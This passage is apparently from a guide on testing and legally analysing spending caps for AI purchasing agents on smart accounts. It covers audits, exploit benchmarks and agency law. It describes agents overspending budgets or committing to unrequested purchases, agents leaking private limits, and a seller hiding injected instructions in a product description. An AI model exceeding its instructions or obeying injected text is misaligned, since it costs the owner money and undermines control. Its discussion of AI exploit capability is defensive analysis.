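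Article 36 probably does not cover the firm's spending cap, because the cap controls payments and the firm deployed it for its own use. Article 36 might cover a supplier's contract that released a dataset on payment, but the supplier or its software vendor would then have the duty to include a stop mechanism.

The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons, which include unclear terms such as "robustness", a lack of common standards, and a possible conflict between the stop mechanism and public blockchains with unchangeable records. The last reason is only partly convincing, since a developer can include a stop function before deploying the contract. It is harder to decide who should control that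 function on a decentralised system.

The committee's draft would keep the article. It accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention, but argues that deleting the article would remove minimum safeguards for security and control. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text circulated among member states on 29 May, would still delete it.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, reports that negotiations can begin once Parliament adopts its own position. At that date the deletion was still a proposal, and Article 36 remained in force.

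## Testing whether the cap holds

A cap of 500 USDC a day protects the firm only if the code enforces it in every case, including cases its developers didn't foresee. The firm can check some of these cases itself before it deposits 20,000 USDC in the contract, but it depends on independent reviewers for the rest.

### Stating the property

A test needs a property, which is a statement that must stay true whatever the agent does. Coinbase's and MetaMask's daily limits reset at fixed times, so the property for a 500 USDC limit is that no more than 500 USDC leaves the account between one reset and the next. Up to 1,000 USDC can still leave within 24 hours if the agent spends just before and just after a reset. A firm that needs to keep spending to 500 USDC in any 24 hours can halve the daily limit to 250, but then the agent can never buy a dataset for 450.

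The firm should also require that only the agent's key can use the permission, and that no funds can leave under it after it is revoked. It should test that payments within the allowance go through, since a contract that refused every payment would satisfy all the other requirements.

### Cases to test

A developer can run the tests on a local copy of the blockchain, where the developer sets the clock and no real money moves. Mistakes often sit at the edges of a period. For the permission that runs from 1 November to 1 December, the tests might be these, in order:

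| Request | Time (UTC) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 USDC | 31 October, 23:59:59 | Refused |
| 500 USDC | 1 November, 00:00:00 | Paid |
| 0.000001 USDC | 1 November, 23:59:59 | Refused |
| 500.000001 USDC | 2 November, 00:00:00 | Refused |
| 500 USDC | 2 November, 00:00:00 | Paid |
| 1 USDC | 1 December, 00:00:00 | Refused |

Such tests catch real discrepancies. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask DeleGator* (2024), a review of MetaMask's delegation code, found that a delegation should work from its start time according to the code's comments, but the code accepted it only after that time. This one-second error is harmless, but a similar error in resetting the agent's allowance could give it a second allowance.

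The next tests use several permissions at once. If two sub-agents share a delegation of 500 USDC a day, the contract should reject any payment that takes their combined spending above 500. The developer should test this with the payments in separate transactions and with both in one transaction, because some faults appear only when two permissions are active together. Diligence found such a fault in a MetaMask condition that requires the account to receive a minimum payment. If two delegations each required 10 USDC, a single payment of 10 could satisfy both.

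Revocation needs its own tests, particularly if several people control the account. Suppose two of the firm's three signers approve a delegation and one of them later leaves. If they approved it by signing off-chain, MetaMask's contract checks their signatures at each use, so removing the departed signer from the account stops the delegation. If they stored the approval on the blockchain, it stays valid until the account disables it. Diligence also noted that the account can re-enable a disabled MetaMask delegation, but not a revoked Coinbase permission.

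Unusual tokens can break code that works with USDC. Cantina, which organises security reviews, found three examples in a 2026 review of Coinbase's SpendRouter, the contract that forwards withdrawn tokens to a fixed recipient:

- Some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer. The router receives less than it asked for, tries to forward the full amount, and the payment fails.
- USDT, another dollar stablecoin, rejects a new approval while an old one remains. If the account had already approved Coinbase's manager for USDT, every later withdrawal would fail until the owner cleared that approval.
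- stETH, a token that represents ether on deposit, rounds each transfer. The recipient can get up to four of the token's smallest units less than the agent paid.

None of these lets the agent exceed its cap, but the first two can stop it from making any payments. A firm that uses only USDC can skip most of these tests, provided the permission actually excludes other tokens.

The last group of tests covers failed transfers. If a transfer fails, the network normally cancels the whole transaction, including the addition to the running total, so a failed payment of 400 USDC should leave the day's allowance unchanged. Some tokens instead return "false" when a transfer fails and let the transaction continue. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze found that MetaMask's limit for several tokens would treat such a transfer as successful. The agent would lose 400 of its allowance without paying anybody, and the firm's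 accounts might show the supplier as paid. The developer should therefore check both the recipient's balance and the transaction's status after each test.

### Random testing and formal proof

Handwritten tests cover only the cases the developer thinks of. In random testing, or fuzzing, a program generates thousands of sequences of payments, resets and revocations, and checks after every step that the cap still holds. If the cap fails in any sequence, the developer can replay that sequence to find the fault.

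A run without failures proves much less. If a fault appears only in the second of the reset, which is one second in 86,400, then 10,000 payments at random times would miss it about 89 percent of the time. The developer would need roughly 260,000 payments for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. It is more efficient to choose many of the times from the few seconds around each reset, and many of the amounts from just above and below the allowance.

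A formal proof covers every possible sequence. For a daily limit of 500, the running total starts at zero, and the contract resets it to zero before processing the first payment in each new period. The contract adds a payment only if the new total would be at most 500, so the total can never exceed the limit. Software can check this argument against the actual code, including details that a person might skip, such as what happens when a number grows too large for its field.

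But the proof holds only if the USDC contract moves exactly the requested amount and the agent has no other route to the money. It would not rule out a fault in how the capping contract checks the owner's signature, because it covers only the running total. A correct proof can also be of the wrong property, such as a limit of 500 per permission when the firm wanted 500 in total.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fuzzing and other traditional tools cannot reason about economic rules that span several contracts. This seems too strong for fuzzing, because a developer who can write such a rule as code can test it with a fuzzer. But the fuzzer won't supply the rule, and independent reviewers are useful partly because they think of rules the developers missed.

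### What reviewers found in Coinbase's contracts

The code repository for Base's permissions lists a private audit dated 29 October 2024, a public competition in November, and a second private audit dated 10 December. All three covered the Spend Permission Manager, the shared contract that enforces Coinbase's caps.

Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* reports the most serious results. Reviewers found two critical faults in the handling of ERC-6492, a standard for checking signatures from smart accounts that are not yet on the blockchain. An attacker could have drained wallets by supplying malicious inputs. A cap of 500 USDC would not have limited the loss, because the manager is an owner of every account that uses it and can reach the whole balance. The reviewers also found weaknesses in the approval logic and insufficient checks on periods. Coinbase fixed both critical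 faults, one medium-severity fault and two low-severity faults.

Cantina also ran the public competition on the code behind Base's permissions, from 30 October to 6 November 2024. Anyone could look for faults in the two contracts, and the advertised prize pot was $75,000 if someone found a valid high-severity fault. Participants made 395 submissions, but Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Competition Audit* lists only 6 low-severity and 11 informational findings, including ways to block payments and missing checks for revocation. Coinbase acknowledged all 17 findings but did not fix any of them.

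With that much money on offer, a week without a serious finding is fairly good evidence. The evidence is weaker for the signature library the contracts relied on, which had not been formally audited at the time. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions ERC-6492 Audit* re-examines signatures and a function that combines withdrawal with spending. It reports one low-severity finding, which Coinbase fixed, and eight informational findings, two of which Coinbase fixed.

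### What reviewers found in MetaMask's contracts

MetaMask's framework changes more often than Coinbase's manager, and Diligence has reviewed it repeatedly. Consensys Diligence followed the original review with *Metamask Delegation Framework* (2024), which covers changes made by August, and *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), which covers changes made by October. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze reviewed further changes in April 2025.

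| Review | Scope | Effort | Findings | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Most of the contracts | Two reviewers | 6 medium, 16 minor | Reviewers did not check the proposed fixes |
| August 2024 | Changes, with five new conditions | 20 person-days | 2 major, 2 minor | All four, the minor ones through documentation |
| October 2024 | Changes, with four new conditions | 5 person-days | 2 minor | One |
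| April 2025 | Limit for several tokens, and a swap contract | Two reviewers, 14–23 April | 2 major, 2 medium, 3 minor, 6 unrated | 1 major, 2 minor, 3 unrated |

Both major findings in August 2024 concerned delegations that charge for their use. The user attaches a permission to collect the payment, and somebody watching pending transactions could have used that permission to pay for their own action. MetaMask fixed this by tying the payment to the person who submits it.

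In October 2024 the reviewers warned that checking a balance before and after a transaction is risky if other transfers can happen in between. MetaMask acknowledged the risk but did not change the code. The other finding was that a length check was in the wrong place, and MetaMask moved it.

One of the two major findings in April 2025 was that failed transfers were counted as successful. MetaMask responded with a warning in its documentation. The other finding was that the limit for several tokens searched its whole list at each payment. With perhaps 100 tokens listed, a payment could need more computation than fits in one block, and the agent could not spend the tokens near the end of the list. MetaMask fixed this by letting the caller state the token's position.

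The medium-severity findings from April were that MetaMask's swap contract doesn't check how much the account receives and that anyone can reuse the signed price data until it expires. MetaMask changed neither, saying it trusts its own pricing service to supply proper data. An owner who caps trading losses would therefore depend on that service for protection against a bad price, unless the owner added a separate condition.

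"Acknowledged" in these reviews usually means the fault or limitation is still in the code, so the firm should read those findings first. It also shouldn't compare reviews by counting labels. Diligence uses "medium" for problems it doesn't consider security vulnerabilities, yet in 2024 it gave that label to a problem that let one payment satisfy a condition twice.

Each review applies to one version of the code, which the reviewers identify by a hash. The firm should confirm that the deployed contract matches a reviewed version, and check again after any upgrade. The software around the contract needs review as well, since a correct contract will enforce whatever terms the owner signs. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask* (2025), a review that took 4.5 person-weeks, covers the wallet component through which people grant permissions.

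### Conditions that work as coded and miss their purpose

In its first review, Diligence warned that owners have high-level aims, while the contracts that enforce conditions check low-level details. For example, an owner might want to avoid selling ether too cheaply, but the contract checks only whether a particular number has risen. Diligence considered incorrect use of conditions one of the system's main security risks.

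A condition that requires a minimum rise in a balance can pass even when the firm loses more than the cap allows. Suppose a firm wants to lose no more than 10 USDC when its agent sells 0.125 ETH, worth 500 USDC, so it requires the account's USDC balance to rise by at least 490 during the transaction. Suppose also that a supplier's contract owes the firm a refund of 490 USDC. If the refund arrives during the transaction, the condition passes even if the buyer pays nothing. The firm has then lost ether worth 500 USDC and received only money it was already owed.

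More tests of the condition's code would not reveal this, because the code meets its specification. The firm has to test whether the condition achieves its aim, by comparing the value of everything the firm owns or is owed before and after each sale. Diligence recommended receiving the payment at a new address used for nothing else, so that no other income can count towards the minimum. It accepted that the original condition may be impossible to use safely on an account that receives regular payments.

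A plain spending cap can have the same gap between aim and code. Before choosing any conditions, the firm could write its aim in one sentence, such as "the agent can never cost us more than 500 USDC a day". It could then ask a reviewer to look for ways to violate that aim while still obeying the code.

### How well AI systems find flaws

An owner can also ask an AI system to review a cap, and so can an attacker. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced exploits that worked in a simulator for 207 of them, or 51 percent. Some of these incidents may have been in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that attackers exploited after its training data ended.

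EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, separately tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit smart contract flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the number of tasks when the benchmark launched in February 2026, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives matching scores. CyberChainBench, from June 2026, tests the same three skills on real incidents.

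| Benchmark | Task | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | Find | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| EVMbench | Fix | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| EVMbench | Exploit | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| CyberChainBench | Find | From 541 incidents | 37.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberChainBench | Fix | 94 | 23.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberChainBench | Exploit | 200 | 43.7% (GPT-5.5) |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now reports 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. At that rate of improvement, scores from mid-2026 probably understate what current systems can do.

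Scores are not comparable across benchmarks because EVMbench runs exploits on an empty local blockchain, while CyberChainBench uses copies of real ones with their original balances and surrounding contracts. OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four vulnerabilities labelled high severity in EVMbench's dataset could not be exploited in practice. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) object that the benchmark tested only 14 combinations of model and software and that it relies on data from audit contests.

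Even so, the best systems missed more than half of the known flaws in both benchmarks, which suggests that a clean report from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a contract is safe. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one problem. Several separate runs are therefore more useful than a single run, but they don't replace a human review.

Every contract in these benchmarks had a known flaw, so a high exploit score doesn't show what share of all contracts are open to attack. Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and the models found two new flaws. That is fewer than one per thousand contracts, although the contracts were mostly small tokens rather than wallet code.

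### What this means for a shared cap

If 10,000 accounts that use Coinbase's manager each held 20,000 USDC, a flaw like the critical ones from 2024 could expose $200 million. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an exploit yields depends mainly on how much the contract holds, not on how complex the flaw is. Attackers therefore have far more reason to use AI systems to attack a shared cap than one a single firm wrote for itself.

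A shared cap also gets more attention from defenders. OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts undergo more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit than those in its benchmark. A condition that the firm wrote itself may have had no reviewer, and its 20,000 USDC could still repay an attacker who spends very little on the search. For most owners, a shared contract that several teams have reviewed is probably safer, even though a failure would affect all of its users at once.

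The low scores for fixing flaws matter more when many accounts share the code. Huang and colleagues could test fixes on only 94 of their 541 incidents, mainly because most of the contracts had no upgrade mechanism. If nobody can replace a shared contract's code, each account owner has to leave it separately while attackers are already exploiting it. In the version of MetaMask's manager that Diligence reviewed in 2024, the contract's owner could pause all delegations, which would give account owners time to leave but would also stop every user's agent.

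The firm should rehearse removing the manager from its account, because revoking the agent's permission might not stop an attacker who can get around permissions. To stop such an attacker, the firm has to remove the manager as an owner or move the money to another account, and any timelock has to let it do so at once.

### Starting with a small balance

A fault in the cap can expose the whole account, so the firm should start with an amount it can afford to lose. It might put 50 USDC in the smart account, set a cap of 5 USDC a day, and repeat the main tests with real payments. Real payments can reveal mistakes that don't show up on a local copy, such as the wrong token address, an allowance in the wrong unit, or a revocation that fails because the sender has no ether for the fee. If nothing goes wrong for two weeks, the firm can raise the cap and the balance in steps.

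A trial without incidents shows that the cap works in ordinary use. It shows little about whether the cap would hold against attackers, who have no reason to bother with 50 USDC or may be waiting for a larger balance.

The firm can also keep the balance low permanently. A cap of 500 USDC a day limits a week's spending to 3,500. If the firm keeps that much in the capped account and the other 16,500 in an account that has never added the manager, a flaw in the manager can cost it 3,500 instead of 20,000. Somebody then has to refill the capped account by hand each week.

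### Comparing outflows with the cap

While the agent is running, a program it can't access should add up each day's outflows and compare the total with the cap. The program should take its figures from the token contract's records, not the agent's report. It can then check its total against the manager's running total, which Base documents.

Suppose the USDC contract shows that 620 USDC left the account on Tuesday, but the manager recorded only 500. The other 120 left by another route, perhaps a payment by the owner, an old token approval or a second permission. If both records show 500 but the firm's invoices add up to only 430, the cap held, but the agent spent 70 USDC that the invoices don't account for. With Coinbase's basic design, the program also has to trace payments from the agent's own address, because withdrawals go there first.

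The comparison has to include every token the account holds on every blockchain. The logs may also have gaps. In 2024 Diligence found that MetaMask's delegation manager recorded no event when somebody used a delegation, so a monitoring program would have had to reconstruct each use from the transactions.

The firm can test the cap once a month by using the agent's key to request a payment just above the remaining allowance, to an address the firm controls. Even months of outflows below 500 USDC don't make this test unnecessary, because the agent may never have tried to spend more. If the contract refuses the payment, the firm loses at most a small fee. If the payment goes through, the firm still has the money and knows it must stop the agent.

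## Who is bound when the agent exceeds its instructions

A spending cap controls only payments, even if it passes every test. A contract generally forms when one party accepts the other's offer, and the agent can accept an offer by email or on a seller's website without sending anything to the blockchain. It can also spend money within the cap on things the firm never wanted. What the firm owes in either case depends on contract law, and may differ from what the smart account lets the agent pay.

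Suppose the firm has told its agent to buy weather data, and three things go wrong under the cap of 500 USDC a day:

1. The agent pays 400 USDC for shipping data that nobody asked for. The payment is within the cap and goes through.
2. The agent accepts an offer of satellite images for 5,000 USDC. The smart account refuses the payment, and the seller demands the money from the firm.
3. Another seller, who knows about the cap, splits a 5,000 USDC order for satellite images into ten daily payments of 500. Each payment goes through.

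In the first case the firm wants its money back, and in the second it wants to avoid paying. In the third it may want both, if somebody notices after a few days. The second case could be the most expensive, because the cap doesn't limit what the agent can promise. An order for 500,000 USDC would fail at the same point and leave the same question open.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

Countries that want a rule for such cases can copy one from the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing each action, including systems with unpredictable output. Under Article 5, a party can't escape a contract solely because no person reviewed what its system did.

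Article 7 covers attribution, or whose act it was. Any procedure the parties have agreed on for deciding this applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the act, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefits. In all three cases that person is the firm, which set the agent to work, chose its limits and would receive the data. Setting the cap is a form of control, so it also supports attributing the act to the firm.

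The purchase can be attributed to the firm even if the firm didn't know about it or the outcome was unexpected. Attribution rules out the idea that the software itself made the deal, but it doesn't create a debt on its own. Other law, such as the rules on mistake, determines the consequences. The firm keeps any claim it has against the company that supplied the agent.

Under UNCITRAL's Article 8, the seller can't rely on the agent's act if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. The guide explains that an act is unexpected if the firm would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known. The article also covers programming errors and interference by third parties, which would include an attacker who tricks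 the agent with injected instructions.

The firm would probably lose the first case under this test. The second condition fails because the seller of the shipping data does not know what the firm asked its agent to buy. The first condition is doubtful too, because buying the wrong thing is an ordinary error for this kind of software. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a study in which AI agents shopped online for a phone. The agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10 percent of the time, approaching 20 percent with a mid-range budget. An owner who deploys software with that record would struggle to argue that a bad purchase was unforeseeable.

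The second case depends on whether the seller knew about the cap. A seller who did not know can rely on the agent's acceptance, even if the order surprises the firm. If the seller did know, the firm still has to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to promise 5,000 USDC. The seller can answer that a spending cap does not stop an agent from making promises, and that the firm should have realised this.

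The firm's defence is strongest in the third case, because the seller arranged the payments around the cap. Under the guide, however, the firm's expectations are judged at the time of each act. The order may have been unexpected on the first day, but by the fifth day the firm's own monitoring shows four identical payments to one seller, and the firm will struggle to argue that it could not have expected another. An owner who notices such a pattern and says nothing weakens its defence with each further payment.

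If someone injected instructions into the agent, whether the firm is bound depends on who did it. A seller who hid the instructions in a product description can't hold the firm to the deal, because the seller plainly knew that the firm didn't expect the purchase. If a stranger injected them, an innocent seller can still hold the firm to the deal.

The drafters made Article 8 optional because some thought existing law was enough and worried that a new rule could interfere with it. The whole Model Law is only a proposal until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, issued on 1 September, covers its model laws only up to the one from 2022. It therefore lists no enactments of this one, though a country could have borrowed the text without appearing there. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law, meant to help Commonwealth countries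 adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. Article 8 indicates how lawmakers think about the problem, but for now the firm should not count on it as a defence.

### Electronic agents in US law

The United States has had statutes on the subject for a quarter of a century. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cahill on AI agents in on-chain finance, discusses the two main ones. The first is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute enacted by every state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures and records. The second is the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN).

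UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. E-SIGN likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

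Neither statute addresses whether the program was allowed to make the deal, because UETA's drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool through which its owner acts. Nobody asks whether a fax machine had authority to send an order. If the order came from the firm's machine on the firm's behalf, the firm sent it. With an employee, it also matters what the employer permitted. The statutes leave that question out because a tool has no permission to exceed.

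Under this approach the firm has probably bought both the shipping data and the satellite images. Its instructions limited neither purchase in a way that counts under the statutes, and the cap affects only whether the firm pays on time. The firm would have to look for relief elsewhere in contract law, such as the rules on mistake.

But the drafters had predictable software in mind, and Cahill knows of no court that has squarely applied either statute to a semi-autonomous AI agent. Courts have long attributed the acts of simpler automated systems to the businesses that use them, and Cahill cites a 1972 federal appeals decision, *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, as an example. A judge could extend that reasoning to a language model, or could decide that software which chooses its own steps needs a different rule. Cahill advises owners to assume that they could bear all the consequences of what their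 agents do, whether or not they foresaw them. This is a sensible warning to clients, but not a prediction of how courts will rule.

### Actual and apparent authority

Whether an agent had permission to make a deal is a question for the law of agency. In that law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal must honour deals within the agent's actual authority, which is the power the principal has given the agent. The principal may also have to honour deals within the agent's apparent authority, which is the power the other party reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough to create apparent authority.

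To see what this would change, suppose a human buyer made the three purchases.

The buyer had no actual authority to pay 400 USDC for shipping data, because the firm had asked for weather data. If the firm had said "get whatever the forecast needs", the purchase might have been within the buyer's authority, so a principal that gives vague instructions can lose this defence. The seller could also argue apparent authority. That argument would be easy to make if the firm had introduced the buyer as its purchasing officer or had paid for similar data before, and much harder if the seller had never dealt with the firm.

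The order for 5,000 USDC is similar. A purchasing officer can often place orders of that size, and a private limit doesn't protect the firm against a seller who has no reason to suspect one. But a seller who knew that the buyer needed approval above 500 USDC couldn't reasonably believe that the buyer was free to order ten times that amount.

Splitting the order doesn't improve the seller's position if the limit was meant to control what the buyer could commit to. Someone who divides an invoice so that every part falls below the approval threshold knows that the whole would need approval. But a daily limit may have another purpose. If the firm only wanted to spread its payments over time, ten instalments of 500 are what it intended. No one can tell from a cap of 500 USDC a day which purpose the firm had.

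A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, and may do so just by keeping the benefit. A firm that finds unwanted shipping data on its server should therefore tell the seller promptly and not use the data while it disputes the purchase.

These rules are harder to apply to software, starting with apparent authority. Cahill points out that when an AI agent connects to a service through an access key or a wallet address, it is unclear what the owner has communicated to the service's operator. The seller might argue that anyone who funds a program's wallet means the program to spend. That argument is reasonable for a 400 USDC purchase but weaker for an order the wallet can't cover. No court appears to have decided whether funding an agent's wallet counts as a statement of the agent's authority.

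An employee who ignores instructions when buying something can owe compensation to the employer, and sometimes to the seller. A software agent has no money and owes no legal duties, so the firm or the seller bears the whole loss unless a supplier of the software is liable.

### The argument over applying agency law to AI

Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar whose work Gilbert + Tobin discuss, argues that agency law is the right starting point because algorithms act for companies much as human agents would. She calls these algorithms "constructive agents". A court would treat the software as an agent only to work out what its owner owes, without granting it legal personality. Gilbert + Tobin add that this approach is practical because courts judge intention largely from words and acts, and two AI agents that negotiate with each other leave a complete record of both.

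Scholz's approach would appeal to the firm mainly because the firm's instructions would matter again, and to sellers because an owner who presented an agent as its buyer couldn't later use private instructions to avoid being bound.

The formal objection is that a legal agent has to be a person who consents to the role. Scholz's word "constructive" is a way around this, since courts sometimes act as if a legal relationship existed in order to reach a fair result. Gilbert + Tobin also report a proposal to go further and give autonomous AI legal personality, as the law has done for companies. Mortimer, a Canadian commentator, objects that companies could then use their AI systems as scapegoats. Air Canada tried something like this when its chatbot wrongly told customers they could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline argued that it didn't have to answer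 for the mistake because the chatbot was legally distinct from the company. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

Cahill raises a more practical objection. Agency law assumes that the principal has set a scope for the agent's work, but an owner may give an AI agent a broad goal, such as earning a certain return in lending markets, and let it choose the steps, which makes it hard to say where its authority ends. The rules on a human agent's assistants also fit poorly when software creates sub-agents that nobody specifically approved. The objection is weaker for a purchasing agent with a written list of what to buy, because a court can compare the purchase with the list.

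*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a different reason not to apply agency law directly to AI agents. The law manages people through incentives and penalties, and software responds to neither. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to identify problems, such as agents exceeding their authority, and prevent them with engineering. One of their main tools is the API, because an agent that works through an API can do only what the API allows.

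This is a good argument for controlling agents through engineering such as a spending cap, but it is less helpful once a dispute has started. The smart account can block a payment of 5,000 USDC, but a court still has to decide whether the firm owes the money. The firm could apply Desai and Riedl's idea earlier by making the agent place every order through a program that rejects orders totalling more than 500 USDC. That would prevent many disputes like the second case, and it would prevent the third if the program counted the whole order rather than each instalment. An agent with an email account could still bypass the program by emailing an order.

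A third view does not rely on agency law. Gilbert + Tobin describe a theory by a writer named Oliver, in which anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers, and intends to be bound even though those terms are still unknown. Courts would then not have to ask what the program believed or intended, an inquiry Oliver thinks would be difficult and expensive for them. But under this theory, an owner who gave narrow instructions may be no better off than one who gave none.

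The choice among these views matters most in the second and third cases:

| View of the software | 400 USDC on unrequested data | Order for 5,000 USDC | Ten payments of 500 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Firm bound | Firm bound, unless a rule on mistake applies | Firm bound, unless a rule on mistake applies |
| A constructive agent | Firm bound if the agent had apparent authority | Firm bound if the seller reasonably thought the agent could place such orders | Firm probably not bound, if the cap was a limit on authority |
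| An open offer | Firm bound | Firm bound | Firm bound, unless the cap was a term of the offer |

These are inferences from each view, since no court has tested any of the three on facts like these. Under the open offer theory, the firm in the last column has some basis for arguing that it isn't bound. An offer can contain limits, and a seller who knew of a limit would have trouble arguing that the offer had none. But the cap would help the firm only if it meant "my agent may not commit me to more than this", and a daily payment limit doesn't clearly mean that.

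### Quoine v B2C2

If the agent is a tool, the law of mistake is the firm's main hope among the options in the table. In some legal systems, a party that was mistaken about something fundamental can escape a contract if the other party knew of the mistake. When programs make the deal, it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine. The Singapore courts addressed this question in *Quoine v B2C2*, which ended in 2020.

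According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the facts, Quoine ran a platform for trading bitcoin, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. A technical problem cut the platform off from outside market prices, and B2C2's algorithm began bidding at a preset fallback price. The falling price on the platform also triggered margin calls (demands for more collateral) on other traders' accounts. Those traders' algorithms responded by selling at the best price available on the platform, which was B2C2's. B2C2 acquired bitcoin worth millions of dollars at a rate 250 times better than the market's.

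Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have realised the price was a mistake, which would have made the contracts void. It said the court should therefore treat the algorithms as legal agents and attribute their "knowledge" of the mistake to the people who used them.

The courts rejected this. They treated the programs as mere machines because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and had no minds of their own. The relevant knowledge was the programmer's, and the algorithms had run exactly as programmed.

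In the third case, if a salesperson read the cap and proposed ten payments, the court can ask what the salesperson knew. If the seller's software reads every customer's cap and splits orders automatically, a court following *Quoine* would ask what the software's programmer knew. The programmer knew that the software would work around spending caps, which helps the firm. But the programmer knew nothing about this firm or why it had set its cap, and the court might want proof of more specific knowledge before undoing the contract.

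*Quoine* is much less helpful if the seller uses a language model that split the order into instalments without being programmed to. The courts' reasoning rested on software that behaved exactly as its programmer intended, whereas a language model's output isn't fixed in advance. A later court could therefore fairly say that the case doesn't apply, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it anyway.

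UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on the same question. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, which is close to the approach in *Quoine*. They left the rule out because legal systems and circumstances vary so much, and because they preferred to let judges identify the relevant factors in each case.

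### Whether a public cap puts sellers on notice

In several of these disputes, the firm does better if the seller knew about the cap. Since a smart account's cap is generally public, the firm might claim that every seller has notice of it, whether or not the seller looked. The closest support for this claim is the second condition of Article 8, which covers what the seller ought to have known. But that condition is about whether the seller should have known that the firm didn't expect the *deal*, and information about a cap is only part of the evidence for that.

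The first weakness in the claim is that a public record can be hard to find. In Coinbase's basic design, the seller receives the money from the agent's own address and would have to trace it back to the smart account, then find the right permission. An owner can also sign a permission off-chain, and it then doesn't appear on the blockchain until the agent first uses it. If a signing service enforces the cap, there is no public record of it.

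Even a seller who could find the cap may have no reason to look for it. A website that sells data for 2 USDC per request can't sensibly investigate each customer's wallet. But a few minutes of checking seems reasonable for an order of 5,000 USDC from an unknown AI agent, particularly if sellers in that trade usually do it. A court that applied an "ought to have known" test would probably give weight to the size of the order and the trade's usual practice. As more sellers use tools that display a customer's limits, any seller will find it harder to claim not to have known about them.

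The larger problem is that a seller who did read the cap could still honestly conclude that the order was acceptable and that payment would take some time to arrange. The cap only limits this key to moving 500 USDC a day from this account. The firm may have other accounts, pay large invoices by bank transfer, or intend to approve large purchases by hand. The same records also show a balance of 20,000 USDC, which suggests that the firm can afford the images.

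Evidence that the seller actually knew of the limit is much stronger than a public record, and such knowledge may be fairly common. In the phone-shopping study, agents buying for users routinely disclosed private budget limits despite instructions not to. If the firm's agent writes "I can only spend 500 USDC a day" during the negotiation, the firm can produce the message to show that the seller was told. The refused payment in the second case is also useful evidence, though it comes after the agent has accepted the order. A seller that then proposes ten instalments can no longer claim it was unaware of a limit.

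No court is known to have ruled on whether a readable cap gives notice to the people who deal with an agent. Until one does, a firm that wants sellers to know about its cap should tell them directly, before they take an order, and explain what the cap means.

### Whether everything the code permits is authorised

Sellers can make a matching argument that the firm authorised the purchase, because the firm wrote the rule that allowed the payment of 400 USDC. In the third case, the seller can argue the same for all ten payments.

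The argument fails because a limit on spending doesn't authorize every purchase under the limit. An employer that issues a company card with a $500 limit hasn't agreed that the employee may buy a television with it. The firm chose 500 USDC to leave room for one expensive dataset a month, and the smart account can't check whether a purchase is the one the firm intended. According to UNCITRAL's guide, code can contain the terms of a contract, but often it only carries out a contract whose terms are somewhere else. A spending cap is usually of the second kind, and the instruction to buy weather data is outside it.

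People often connect the idea that code defines what is allowed with *United States v. Eisenberg*, a criminal case about Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts. Prosecutors accused Avraham Eisenberg of manipulating the price of the platform's MNGO token to take $110 million. Part of his defence was that the platform's code permitted what he did. A jury convicted him, but Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out two of the convictions and acquitted him of the third charge.

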